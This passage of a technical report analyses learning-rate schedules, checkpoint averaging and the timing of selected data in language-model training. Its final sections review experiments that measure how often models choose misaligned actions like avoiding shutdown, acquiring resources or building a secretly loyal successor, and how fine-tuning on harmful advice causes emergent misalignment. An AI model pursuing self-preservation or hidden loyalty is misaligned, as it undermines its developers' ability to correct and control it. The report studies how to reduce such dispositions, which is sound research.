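T is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, σ² is the noise in the data, b is the batch size, and s is larger for easier learning problems. The first term falls as training takes more steps. In the second term, K gives recent noise more weight than old noise, because later training has had time to correct the old noise.

With a constant batch size, the cleanest data should go last, because noise near the end does the most damage. When the batch size varies, the clean data should go wherever K(T − t)/b(t)² is largest. The batch size is squared because a larger batch both averages out noise and uses up the scarce clean data faster. If the batch size grows toward the end at the rate that would be best for data of uniform quality, this quantity is the same at every step, so the position of the clean data doesn't matter. This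 agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that a strong cooldown cancels the benefit of sorting.

Good data means different things in the two theories. For Zhu and colleagues, it teaches the same things as other data but with fewer errors. In the quadratic model, selected data teaches features that ordinary data doesn't. Documents about a new subject, or about how an assistant should behave, probably fit the quadratic model better.

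Zhu and colleagues propose reducing the batch size when selected data enters, keeping it low for a while, then raising it and lowering the learning rate. They tested the batch-size cut on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights. On selected data, a schedule that cut the batch size to a quarter and then raised it to twice its original size scored 49.07 on average, against 47.71 for one that only raised it. A constant batch of half the original size took the most training steps but scored only 46.94, so taking more steps does not by itself explain the advantage. On ordinary pretraining data, the same cut lowered the score from 33.79 to 33.24.

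The full recipe averaged 51.46 after 108 billion tokens of midtraining, compared with 49.76 for WSD and 48.48 for cosine. In a separate test on public data, the recipe beat the best alternative by 3.3 points in a dense model with 600 million weights and by 5.3 points in the larger model. Of the two versions of WSD in that test, labeled early and late, presumably for when the decay began, the late one scored higher in both models, by 1.1 and 2.0 points.

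At the same learning rate, smaller batches also increase the selected data's influence on the final weights. But they use the hardware less efficiently, and training took 10 to 20 percent longer. Zhu and colleagues compared runs trained on the same number of tokens, so they do not claim that the recipe is better for the same computing time.

### Small datasets and repeated documents

Kotha and Liang used much less selected data in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens, including only 4 million unique tokens from the target domain, which they repeated. They used WSD with a cooldown over the last 10 percent of training. Compared with training on the target data alone at the end, mixing in ordinary text made the target data 1.53 times as efficient for code, 1.85 times for mathematics and 2.06 times for instructions.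 (A value of 2 means the baseline would need twice as much target data to reach the same loss.) Also moving some of the target data into the first stage raised the figures for mathematics and instructions to 2.49 and 4.80, but did not improve the figure for code.

These gains are compatible with the finding that replay hurts unless the rate is already falling, as long as all the target data in the baseline run fell inside the cooldown. The cooldown covered 400 million tokens, 100 times the amount of unique target data, so the data fit inside it unless Kotha and Liang repeated it more than 100 times. With 16 passes, for example, the target data would fill the last 1.6 percent of training, where the rate is below 16 percent of its peak. If ordinary text made up three-quarters of each batch, the target data would start earlier, when the rate was still at 64 percent of its peak. Replay may therefore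 help by exposing the model to target data at higher rates, and also by putting more text between repetitions of the same document.

Kotha and Liang found that replay mattered little once most of the target data was already in the first stage, which fits this explanation. Replay also helped when they fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, raising accuracy by up to 4.5 percent on web navigation and by 2 percent on questions in Basque.

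The learning-rate schedule also affects how many times a developer can repeat data. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares a constant rate with decays that begin at the start of training or after 25, 50 or 75 percent of it. The later the decay began, the more times the model could see the same high-quality data before its loss on held-out text started to rise, and a constant rate allowed the most repetition. The suggested reason is that a model fits repeated documents more closely when the rate is low. This explanation is less certain than the result, because it is hard to reconcile with Bergsma and colleagues' finding that models overfit more to the last batches when the rate stayed high.

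### High shares of selected data late in a cosine schedule

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong varied when code entered training and its share of the mixture. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on a cosine schedule over 128 billion tokens. An 80 percent share gave the lowest loss on code when code entered early, but that share did substantially worse than 10 percent when code entered after 105 billion tokens.

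They suggest that a network becomes less able to change as training goes on. But the learning rate had also fallen by then, to about 8–17 percent of its peak, depending on where the schedule ended. The total amount of code varied too. If the mixture continued to the end of the run, the model saw about 93 billion tokens of code with an early start at an 80 percent share, but only 18 billion with a late start at the same share.

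A low learning rate explains why late code helps less, but it's harder to explain why 18 billion tokens of late code did worse than about 2 billion. The change in data may have been too large for the network to adapt to with small steps, as Li and colleagues conjecture about their own cosine run. If so, raising the learning rate when the code enters should solve the problem. A network that had lost its ability to change would still do badly at the higher rate.

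*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* provides some evidence for the learning-rate explanation. In its runs, a sudden switch to mathematics alone after 200 billion tokens, or about 320 per weight, worked best as long as the learning rate stayed high. But the models in Liu and colleagues' late-start runs had seen about 650 and 1,500 tokens per weight, so loss of flexibility could still have contributed.

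### Choosing a schedule

All of these experiments measured loss on held-out text or scores on benchmarks, and none measured a disposition.

With that limit, the results suggest making the choices in this order:

1. Count the selected tokens, including repetitions, as a share of the whole run.
2. Find out whether the learning-rate schedule can still change. If it can't, predict the TREC and put the data where the curve is lowest. If the rate falls throughout the run, this usually means starting earlier and mixing in ordinary text.
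3. If the schedule can change, keep the rate high when the selected data enters, and lower it over roughly the last 10 to 40 percent of the window that contains that data.
4. Choose the share of selected data in each batch. A high share keeps the data late. A low share makes the window longer, which leaves room for a longer cooldown and protects performance on ordinary text.
5. Consider smaller batches from the point where the selected data enters, if the hardware can handle them.

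The table covers a run of 1 trillion tokens, of which 20 billion (2 percent) are selected. The last column gives the number of selected tokens that would have the same summed learning rate if the model saw them all at the peak rate. The WSD cooldowns lower the learning rate linearly to zero.

| Plan | Selected data enters at | Rate starts to fall at | Equivalent at peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to 10% of peak, selected data alone | 980 billion | After warmup | 2 billion |
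| WSD, selected data alone at the end of a 10% cooldown | 980 billion | 900 billion | 2 billion |
| WSD, selected data as 20% of the mixture throughout a 10% cooldown | 900 billion | 900 billion | 10 billion |
| WSD, selected data as 20% of the mixture, late cooldown | 900 billion | 960 billion | 16 billion |
| WSD, selected data alone, late cooldown | 980 billion | 992 billion | 16 billion |

Following the common rule literally means putting the best data at the very end of the cooldown, where the model trains on it at only 10 percent of the learning rate it could have used. Spreading the data through the whole cooldown raises that rate to half of the peak, and a later cooldown raises it to 80 percent.

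The two plans with a late cooldown have the same sum, but using selected data alone leaves only 8 billion tokens for the cooldown, or 0.8 percent of the run, which is probably too short for the model as a whole. If selected data makes up 20 percent of the mix, the cooldown covers 40 billion tokens, or 4 percent of the run. Reducing that share to 8 percent would stretch the window to 250 billion tokens and the cooldown to 100 billion, or 10 percent of the run, which was enough in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A quarter of the run would then follow the earliest selected documents, and much of it would be ordinary text.

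A share of 20 percent with a late cooldown seems like a reasonable first candidate. The developer can compare it with the more common plan of starting the cooldown when the selected data enters. Both plans are identical up to 900 billion tokens, so training the second version from that checkpoint adds only 10 percent to the run's compute. Testing a smaller model with the same proportions can rule out bad options first. If only 5 billion of the 20 billion selected tokens are unique, the model will see each document four times, so the developer should also check whether the loss on held-out selected text starts to rise before the last pass.

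## Averaging checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate

A high learning rate lets selected data move the weights further, but it leaves noise in them that a cooldown would remove. Checkpoint averaging can also remove this noise. The developer saves several copies of the weights near the end of training and uses their mean as the final model. Training never uses the mean, so the learning rate can stay high. Meta reportedly averaged checkpoints for Llama 3, although it also lowered the learning rate.

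Averaging checkpoints reduces noise, but the arithmetic shows that it also weakens the effect of late data, by about as much as a cooldown of the same length.

### Three kinds of average

Let θ₁, θ₂, … θ_N be checkpoints saved at equal intervals, from oldest to newest. A simple average gives them equal weight:

average = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

An exponential average starts with a₁ = θ₁ and moves part of the way toward each new checkpoint:

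aᵢ = α · θᵢ + (1 − α) · aᵢ₋₁

A larger α favors newer checkpoints. The third kind takes its weights from a learning-rate schedule, so that the average imitates a particular cooldown. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, derive a rule for choosing these weights. (The name stands for Warmup-Stable and Merge, and "merging" is their word for averaging.)

### Why an average resembles a cooldown

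Take five equally spaced checkpoints, and let Δ₁ be the sum of all updates between the first and the second, Δ₂ the sum between the second and the third, and so on. The second checkpoint is then θ₁ + Δ₁, and the fifth is θ₁ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄. All five contain the updates made before the first checkpoint, four contain Δ₁, and only the newest contains Δ₄. Their simple average is

θ₁ + 0.8 · Δ₁ + 0.6 · Δ₂ + 0.4 · Δ₃ + 0.2 · Δ₄

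Averaging the checkpoints in a window leaves updates from before the window at full size and shrinks later updates more and more, as if the learning rate had fallen linearly to zero. On average, updates inside the window keep half their size.

The same reasoning works backward. Suppose a developer wants the four stretches of updates to keep fractions k₁ to k₄, none larger than the one before. The weights of the five checkpoints must then be

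1 − k₁, k₁ − k₂, k₂ − k₃, k₃ − k₄ and k₄

The table applies this to the square-root cooldown, with the formula evaluated one-fifth, two-fifths, three-fifths and four-fifths of the way through.

| Average of five checkpoints | Weights, oldest to newest | Fraction kept of Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃, Δ₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 |
| Exponential, α = 0.2 | 0.41, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.59, 0.49, 0.36, 0.20 |
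| Exponential, α = 0.5 | 0.06, 0.06, 0.13, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.94, 0.88, 0.75, 0.50 |
| Derived from a square-root cooldown | 0.45, 0.19, 0.14, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.55, 0.37, 0.23, 0.11 |

An average weighted to match the square-root cooldown gives the oldest checkpoint the most weight, so it is a poor choice for preserving what the model learned from the newest data. An exponential average with a small α has the same problem, because it starts at the oldest checkpoint and moves away from it slowly.

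The AdamW coefficients match this arithmetic. In the example run of 100,000 steps, the last tenth of training supplies 25.9 percent of the final weights at a constant learning rate. A simple average of five checkpoints spread over that tenth lowers that share to 13.4 percent, close to the 13.9 percent under a linear cooldown.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The derivation treats the updates as fixed, but a cooldown changes them. When the rate stays high, late data moves the weights further than it would during a cooldown, so later gradients are computed at different weights. Averaging only reweights the updates from the high-rate run.

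Because of this difference, averaging can leave a model with less of what it learned from late data than a cooldown would. Suppose the model learns a feature from late data, and each of the four stretches at the full rate halves the remaining distance to the feature's target. The five checkpoints are 0, 50, 75, 88 and 94 percent of the way to the target, so their simple average is 61 percent of the way. A linear cooldown over the same steps has a summed learning rate equal to two stretches at the full rate, which brings the model 75 percent of the way. A square-root cooldown has a third of the summed rate of all four stretches, which brings it 60 percent of the way.

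The older checkpoints keep the average further from the target, while a run in cooldown can keep moving toward it with smaller steps. For a feature that the model learns very slowly, the simple average and the linear cooldown give almost the same result. In this simplified setting, with no noise and a fixed target, a model produced by simple averaging never learns more from the data in the window than one produced by a linear cooldown over the same window. A real network could behave differently, since large steps may take it to regions that a run in cooldown never reaches.

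### Averaging when the data stays the same

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested averaging on seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, including translation, speech recognition and image classification. Averaging without lowering the learning rate gave worse final results than an ordinary schedule on every task except medical image reconstruction, where results varied a lot between runs. Using both gave the best results, but the gain over the schedule alone was small. Averaging was more useful during training. Together with a schedule, it reached the benchmark's target scores in 78 percent of the usual number of steps. A window of about 1 percent of the run worked best.

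Language models show a similar pattern, although none of the seven tasks trains the kind this report is about. Luo and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on shuffled web text and compared their average scores on eight benchmarks. The last checkpoint at a constant learning rate scored 47.80, a simple average of the last six checkpoints scored 50.10, and WSD with a cooldown to near zero scored 50.56. Averaging recovered 83 percent of the cooldown's benefit. Tian and colleagues found a smaller gap in a much longer run. At several points between 2 and 10 trillion tokens, an average of four checkpoints from the preceding 100 billion tokens performed about as well as a full cooldown over 100 billion tokens.

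Developers can average checkpoints to estimate what a cooldown would achieve without running one. But if the data doesn't change, there is little evidence that averaging produces a better final model than a cooldown.

### Averaging when better data arrives late

Averaging looks better when the late data differs from the rest. Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion weights, on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They then continued training on a selected dataset for another 400 billion tokens in two separate runs. In one, they lowered the learning rate along a square-root curve throughout, and in the other, they kept it constant and averaged checkpoints saved every 25 billion tokens.

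The cooldown scored 62.67 on average across benchmarks. Averaging checkpoints instead scored 63.01 with an exponential average, 63.95 with a simple average and 64.06 with weights derived from the square-root curve. The simple average still scored higher than the cooldown after identical supervised fine-tuning, 64.07 to 62.90. But its language-modeling loss was slightly higher, at 0.697 against 0.675 for the cooldown. Tian and colleagues interpret the higher loss and better scores together as better generalization.

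The benchmark comparison is probably biased slightly toward averaging. Tian and colleagues report the best-scoring checkpoint for each method. They tried several window lengths for the averages, which gave averaging more chances to score well by luck.

The two versions also gave the selected data different total learning rates. Tian and colleagues consider 12 checkpoints enough for strong results. At their spacing, these span 275 billion tokens, so averaging them keeps all of the updates from the first 125 billion selected tokens and, on average, half of the updates from the rest. In total, averaging keeps 66 percent of the full-rate updates from the selected data, twice the 33 percent kept by a square-root cooldown to zero over all 400 billion tokens. A cooldown that started later would also have given the selected data more weight. The experiment supports keeping the rate high when selected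 data enters, but it doesn't show that averaging is better than a late cooldown.

The length of the window mattered more than the number of checkpoints in it. Longer windows improved the simple and schedule-derived averages, with diminishing returns. In a window of 80 billion tokens, averages of 2, 4, 8 and 16 checkpoints scored 62.77, 63.36, 63.78 and 63.63, while a single checkpoint scored 60.33.

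### Curriculum Model Averaging

Luo and colleagues combined a constant learning rate with data sorted from worst to best, then averaged the last six checkpoints. They call this Curriculum Model Averaging. The table shows mean benchmark scores using their default, an exponential average of the checkpoints.

| Schedule and final model | Shuffled | Sorted | Gain from sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, last checkpoint | 47.80 | 49.37 | 1.57 |
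| Constant rate, averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 | 1.01 |
| WSD to near zero, last checkpoint | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |

Averaging preserved about two-thirds of the gain from sorting, while the cooldown eliminated it. The best averaged model scored only 0.39 points higher than the best WSD model, which could be noise if each result comes from a single run.

The advantage was larger when 29 billion tokens of unfiltered web text came first and 5 billion tokens of better text followed. Averaging checkpoints from training on fully sorted data scored 48.69, 1.20 points above shuffled data with WSD. Sorting each phase separately worked equally well.

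Luo and colleagues then combined averaging with a moderate cooldown that ended at about a third of the peak rate. With the best combination, models trained on sorted data scored 1.64 points higher than models trained on shuffled data with an ordinary cooldown, although the paper's discussion of the midtraining runs gives 1.68. But when the sorted data was unfiltered web text alone, averaging at a constant rate scored 47.06, and adding a moderate cooldown lowered the score to 46.42.

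In *WSM*, Tian and colleagues found no benefit from averaging checkpoints within a cooldown, or from starting a cooldown from an averaged model. These results can be consistent with Luo and colleagues' if the cooldowns in *WSM* ended near zero. Ajroldi and colleagues found that averaging helped a speech model a lot when the learning rate stayed high, but hardly at all when it fell to zero. A cooldown that stops at a third of the peak learning rate leaves noise for averaging to remove.

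### Does the high rate explain the gain?

Luo and colleagues argue that averaging checkpoints works because it reduces noise while keeping the steps on the best data at full size. The steps are full size during training, but averaging shrinks the newest ones in the final model. In a simple average of six checkpoints, the updates made between the last two checkpoints, on the best data, keep only a sixth of their size.

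A shorter averaging window would explain the gain better. Luo and colleagues' cooldowns usually covered 15 to 20 percent of training. If their six checkpoints spanned only a few percent, most of the good data came before the window and counted fully in the average. They don't report how far apart the checkpoints were, so their results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

Its theory also points to the length of the window. Luo and colleagues analyze a simplified problem in which the sorted data moves steadily toward the right answer over M steps, with random noise in another direction. If the rate falls over the last T₀ steps, the expected loss is roughly proportional to

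(T₀/M)² + 1/T₀

The first term is the loss from including older, worse data, and the second is the loss from the remaining noise. Averaging the last T₀ checkpoints of a constant-rate run gives the same result, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The best window grows as M^(2/3). For a million steps, the best window is about 10,000 steps and gives a loss of 0.0002, while a window of 100,000 steps gives 0.01, 50 times as much. In the theory, averaging beats a standard cooldown because the standard cooldown covers a fixed 10 percent of the run. A shorter cooldown does as well as averaging.

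Luo and colleagues also suggest that an average should favor later checkpoints when the data is sorted. On sorted data, their simple average beat an average with weights derived from a square-root cooldown by 0.26 points. But it also won by 0.23 points on shuffled data, where later checkpoints had seen no better text. Their exponential average is hard to use as evidence because the paper defines it in two conflicting ways. With α = 0.2, one formula gives the newest checkpoint 20 percent of the weight and the other gives it 80 percent.

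In the midtraining runs with averaging, sorting only the final 5 billion tokens lowered the score from 47.71 to 47.45, while sorting the first phase as well raised it to 48.69. If large steps on the best late data caused the gain, sorting the final phase should have helped most. Luo and colleagues suggest that sorting the first phase may put harmful documents early enough for the model to forget them.

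A direct test would compare two training runs on the same sorted data. One run would keep the learning rate constant and then average checkpoints, and the other would lower the rate over exactly the window the average covers. The cooldown's shape should match the average, so a simple average should be compared with a linear cooldown.

### The Puro-2B experiments

Many of the same researchers later used the method in a larger run. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the second phase, which covered 960 billion tokens, they either shuffled the data or sorted it by quality within each source, and in both cases lowered the learning rate linearly. In two other versions with sorted data, they returned to a late checkpoint and held the rate constant from there. The table shows average scores on 15 benchmarks.

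| Second phase | Last checkpoint | Averaged checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, rate keeps falling | 55.99 | 55.57 |
| Sorted, rate keeps falling | 57.17 | 57.18 |
| Sorted, rate constant from step 215,000 | 55.64 | 56.80 |
| Sorted, rate constant from step 218,000 | 57.12 | 57.81 |

Averaging checkpoints helped only where the learning rate had stopped falling. It added 1.16 points to the version whose rate stopped falling earlier, at a higher value, and 0.69 points to the one whose rate stopped falling later. This fits the view that averaging removes noise that a cooldown would otherwise remove.

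The run does not test averaging as a replacement for a cooldown, because by step 218,000 of about 222,000 the learning rate had already fallen to around 4 percent of its value at the start of the second phase. The six checkpoints were typically 100 steps apart, so they spanned about 3 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the run. Averaging over so short a span reduces the influence of very little of the late data.

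The released model scored 1.82 points higher than one trained on shuffled data with a falling learning rate, and sorting alone accounted for 1.18 of those points. This conflicts with the earlier 1.5-billion-parameter runs, in which sorting gave almost no benefit when the learning rate fell to near zero. One possible reason is contamination. Luo and colleagues warn that benchmark questions in the later data may have contributed to the gain from sorting. They also chose the released version because it scored best, which makes its lead over the alternatives look somewhat larger than it is.

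The advantage over the shuffled model persisted after fine-tuning. After long fine-tuning on math and code, the released model solved 76.12 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 74.10 percent for the shuffled model. After fine-tuning on a broad mixture, it led by 1.17 points on the 15 benchmarks and by 1.36 points on a test of instruction following. The two models differ in data order, final learning rate and averaging, so the comparison doesn't show which of these had the lasting effect.

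### When the window opens before the data enters

The quality of Luo and colleagues' sorted data rises gradually, but documents meant to teach a disposition may all enter training at one point. If the averaging window starts before that point, the final model will include checkpoints that were not trained on those documents.

Suppose documents about honesty fill the last 5,000 steps of a 100,000-step run with a constant learning rate, and the developer takes a simple average of five equally spaced checkpoints. The numbers in the last column of the table are invented, based on the assumptions that the model admits its mistakes 5 percent of the time before these documents and 73 percent of the time at the last checkpoint, and that the log-odds of admitting a mistake change in proportion to the updates the average keeps.

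| Final model | Updates kept from the honesty documents | Admits mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint, no averaging | 100% | 73% |
| Average from step 97,500 | 75% | 50% |
| Average from step 95,000 | 50% | 27% |
| Average from step 90,000 | 30% | 14% |
| Linear cooldown from step 90,000, no averaging | 25% | 12% |

A linear cooldown from step 90,000 looks slightly worse in the table than an average of checkpoints over the same steps, but it could do much better if the model learns quickly. If 1,000 steps at the full rate were enough to teach the behavior completely, the cooldown would teach all of it, because its last 5,000 steps have a summed learning rate equal to 1,250 full-rate steps. The average would keep only 40 percent of the change, because three of its five checkpoints come before the honesty documents. An average from step 97,500 would keep the whole change.

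A developer who wants to preserve the influence of late data should therefore start the averaging window after that data enters training, and preferably after the model has had time to learn from it. This may require saving checkpoints more often than usual. At the 25-billion-token spacing in *WSM*, a block of 20 billion selected tokens at the end of a run could fall entirely between the last two checkpoints. A short window removes less noise, so it may work best after a moderate cooldown.

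These four studies measured loss, benchmark scores and, for AlgoPerf, performance on tasks such as translation. None measured a disposition, so it is unclear whether a disposition shrinks in proportion to the updates that an average keeps. Memorization does not always shrink that way, since averaged OLMo-2 models often reproduced training text more readily than any of the models they were made from.

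Developers could test this with little compute, because they can calculate many averages from one set of saved checkpoints. They could compare the last checkpoint with averages that start before the honesty documents enter training and averages that start after. As in a test of a cooldown, they would need to give each model the same post-training and calculate the same averages for a control run on ordinary documents.

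## Placing data about values and conduct late in training

If late data has more influence, documents about how an AI system should behave might help most at the end of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added such documents at different stages and tested which actions the resulting models selected in high-stakes situations. Before post-training, adding the documents later had a larger effect. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout did best, and the model trained on them at the end did nearly as well.

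### The documents and the test

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They used other language models to write roughly 15 million documents, including news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Each document describes an AI system that chooses between an aligned and a misaligned action and has reasons for avoiding the one it rejects. The misaligned action would help the system pursue its own goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources.

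They added the aligned documents in three ways:

- throughout pretraining and midtraining, as about 1 percent of the tokens (5.5 billion synthetic tokens in total)
- in midtraining only, again as about 1 percent (500 million synthetic tokens)
- after midtraining only, in a final 1 billion tokens of continued pretraining, half synthetic and half replayed from midtraining (500 million synthetic tokens)

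They trained three more models in the same ways on the misaligned documents and compared them all with a baseline that had no added documents.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one, the model must design its successor to either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Tice and colleagues asked every question in eight formats, which combined four wordings with both orders of the answers, and averaged the results.

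For 2,671 of the questions, the training data included documents about similar scenarios, with an average of about 2,800 aligned documents per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and were held out, with no matching documents. Including aligned documents throughout training reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent on the matched questions and from 40 to 6 percent on the held-out ones, so the model did more than memorize answers to particular questions. Removing most text about AI from the training data, without adding any documents, lowered the rate on matched questions only to 31 percent.

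Random guessing would score 50 percent on this test, so the baseline's 45 percent doesn't show a strong preference for either kind of action. The baseline was also the most prone to picking an answer because of its position. Some of the improvement may come from the documents giving the model any consistent view of how an AI system acts, where it had almost none before.

### How placement changed the results

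All the models then went through the same post-training: two passes over about 2 million example conversations, then preference training on about 270,000 pairs of responses. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-trained models had no system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation).

| Aligned documents | Base, matched | Base, held-out | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, held-out |
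|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Final 1 billion tokens only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

In base models, the later the aligned documents came, the fewer misaligned choices the model made, even though the two late placements used only an eleventh as much synthetic data. Misaligned documents also had a larger effect when they came later. They raised misaligned choices on matched questions to 50.8 percent when the model saw them throughout, 67.2 percent in midtraining and 73.5 percent in the final stage.

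Post-training reduced misaligned choices in the baseline but increased them in all three models trained on aligned documents. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to a mismatch in subject matter. The safety examples in post-training mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the synthetic documents concern deception and power-seeking by the AI system itself.

One way to measure durability is the share of the documents' effect, relative to the baseline, that remains after post-training. Measured in percentage points, documents placed throughout training kept 61 percent of their effect, those in the final stage 45 percent, and those in midtraining 28 percent. In log-odds, which compare rates near zero more fairly, the figures are 61, 24 and 20 percent. Late placement had a larger effect at first, but post-training removed a larger share of it.

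The ranking after post-training also depends on the system prompt. When the prompt told the model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 9.3 percent with documents throughout, 13.8 percent with documents only in midtraining and 9.4 percent with documents only in the final stage, against 33.5 percent for the baseline. Tice and colleagues conclude that placing documents only in midtraining captures most of the benefit. This holds with the prompt, where midtraining alone achieved 81 percent of the reduction seen with documents throughout, but not without a system prompt, where it achieved 49 percent.

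### Dose, learning rate and timing

Besides timing, the placements differed in the amount of synthetic data and the learning rate, which the next table lists. The last column gives the equivalent number of tokens at pretraining's peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, based on the summed learning rate.

| Placement | Synthetic tokens | Share of the data | Average learning rate | Equivalent at peak rate |
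|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 billion |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.19 billion |
| Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 50% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.19 billion |

Documents spread throughout training had about 15 times the summed learning rate of those in either late placement, yet they changed the base model less. This is fairly strong evidence that recency or concentration matters for this test. But the extra training may have added little. During midtraining, the models usually reached their final rate of misaligned choices early, so much less synthetic data might have been enough.

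Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate again before training on the late documents. Pretraining ended at a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Midtraining raised it to 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, about 19 times as high, then lowered it to zero on a cosine schedule. The final stage raised it to the same level and lowered it to zero again. If the documents had instead been in the last billion tokens of pretraining, the average rate for them would have been about a ninth as high. The results therefore support adding a short new stage with its own learning-rate schedule, but they don't show that placing such documents at the end of an existing decay works well.

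The cleanest comparison is between midtraining and the final stage, because both runs used the same synthetic data at the same average learning rate and continued from the baseline's pretraining checkpoint. Moving the documents to the final stage lowered misaligned choices from 6.0 to 0.9 percent in the base model and from 24.2 to 15.2 percent after post-training. Weight decay can explain very little of this difference. Assuming a weight decay of 0.1, an update from the start of midtraining would shrink by only about 13 percent by the end of that stage.

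The effect of concentration is harder to separate from that of recency. The final-stage model saw the documents at 50 times the concentration, as well as having less unrelated text after them. When half of every batch teaches the same thing, the updates probably point in more similar directions. A fair test of recency would put the same concentrated block at the start of midtraining in one run and at the end in another.

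The result also varies between versions of the experiment. In models whose other training data had almost no text about AI, moving the documents from midtraining to the final stage did not improve the base model (2.3 and 2.8 percent). After post-training, the move lowered the rate from 20.4 to 11.9 percent without a system prompt, but only from 12.6 to 12.4 percent with the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless.

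The AdamW coefficients are also a poor guide to the final stage's effect on behavior. The stage lasted about 240 steps and, at a weight decay of 0.1, would supply about 0.3 percent of the final weights, yet it reduced misaligned choices from 44.7 to 0.9 percent. A small change in the weights can be enough to change the answers to a narrow set of questions. The summed learning rate of supervised fine-tuning was almost six times that of the final stage, so post-training could have reversed the change, but it reversed only part of it.

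### Did early documents help?

The model with documents throughout and the midtraining-only model both saw 500 million synthetic tokens in midtraining. They differ mainly in the 5 billion tokens that the first model saw earlier. Before post-training, the model with the extra documents did slightly worse, at 9.2 percent versus 6.0 percent. After post-training, it did much better, at 13.2 percent versus 24.2 percent. The early documents seem to have made the disposition last longer, although they showed no benefit before post-training.

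This could mean that early data has a special role, or that ten times as much additional data has a more lasting effect. No model had the documents only early, and none had 5.5 billion tokens of them late. The models also came from separate pretraining runs with different data orders, and Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. Their standard errors measure variation between the eight question formats, not between runs. Even counting only the variation between formats, the difference between 13.2 and 15.2 percent is about 1.2 standard errors, which is almost no evidence about whether including documents throughout training works better than adding them at the end.

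After post-training, the model that had seen misaligned documents throughout training made misaligned choices 26.9 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for the baseline. The models that had seen them only in midtraining or only in the final stage remained above the baseline, at 44.6 and 45.7 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that long exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, seeing such text only late may be riskier than seeing it throughout, but the difference in how much of it the models saw could again explain the result.

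### What survived more training

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned post-trained models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their post-training levels and did not return to those of the base models. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because it used less than a fifth as many tokens as supervised fine-tuning, and the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in both midtraining and post-training.

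The aligned documents did not protect models fine-tuned on harmful data. Previous research had found that fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned documents throughout.

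The type of document also mattered. In another comparison, stories about kind and reliable AI characters, added during midtraining, had far less effect than the documents about high-stakes choices, even though one set of stories had 880 million tokens. Tice and colleagues say the similarity between the synthetic documents and the test may be the main reason. The held-out questions rule out simple memorization, but they cover the same kinds of situations as the documents. On separate personality tests, post-training removed most of the difference between the models.

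OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) supports this caution. The researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then put it through reasoning post-training without safety data. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the aligned documents still helped, but less. On tests with realistic conversations and multi-step tasks, models trained on aligned documents did not differ consistently from those trained on misaligned ones.

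### The case for starting at the beginning

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of data about values the same and changed when the model saw it. They wrote a constitution, a set of principles for an assistant, and had a language model comment on about 10 percent of the documents in a pretraining set. The comments were written in the first person, averaged 53 tokens, and reflected on how the text relates to the constitution. Half of the annotated data came from documents a classifier had flagged as harmful, and half from harmless ones.

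Their larger models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens. One had the reflections spread throughout training. Another had the same 2.7 billion tokens of reflections only in midtraining, which in this experiment means the cooldown. A third had them both times, and others had none. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning, in which the assistant's answers expressed the same values.

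The models that saw reflections from the beginning followed the constitution better, especially on hard questions. They also made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, with an advantage of 19 percentage points over models that saw reflections only in midtraining and 18 points over models that saw none. Late reflections didn't help on this test. The early models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favored learning and creativity.

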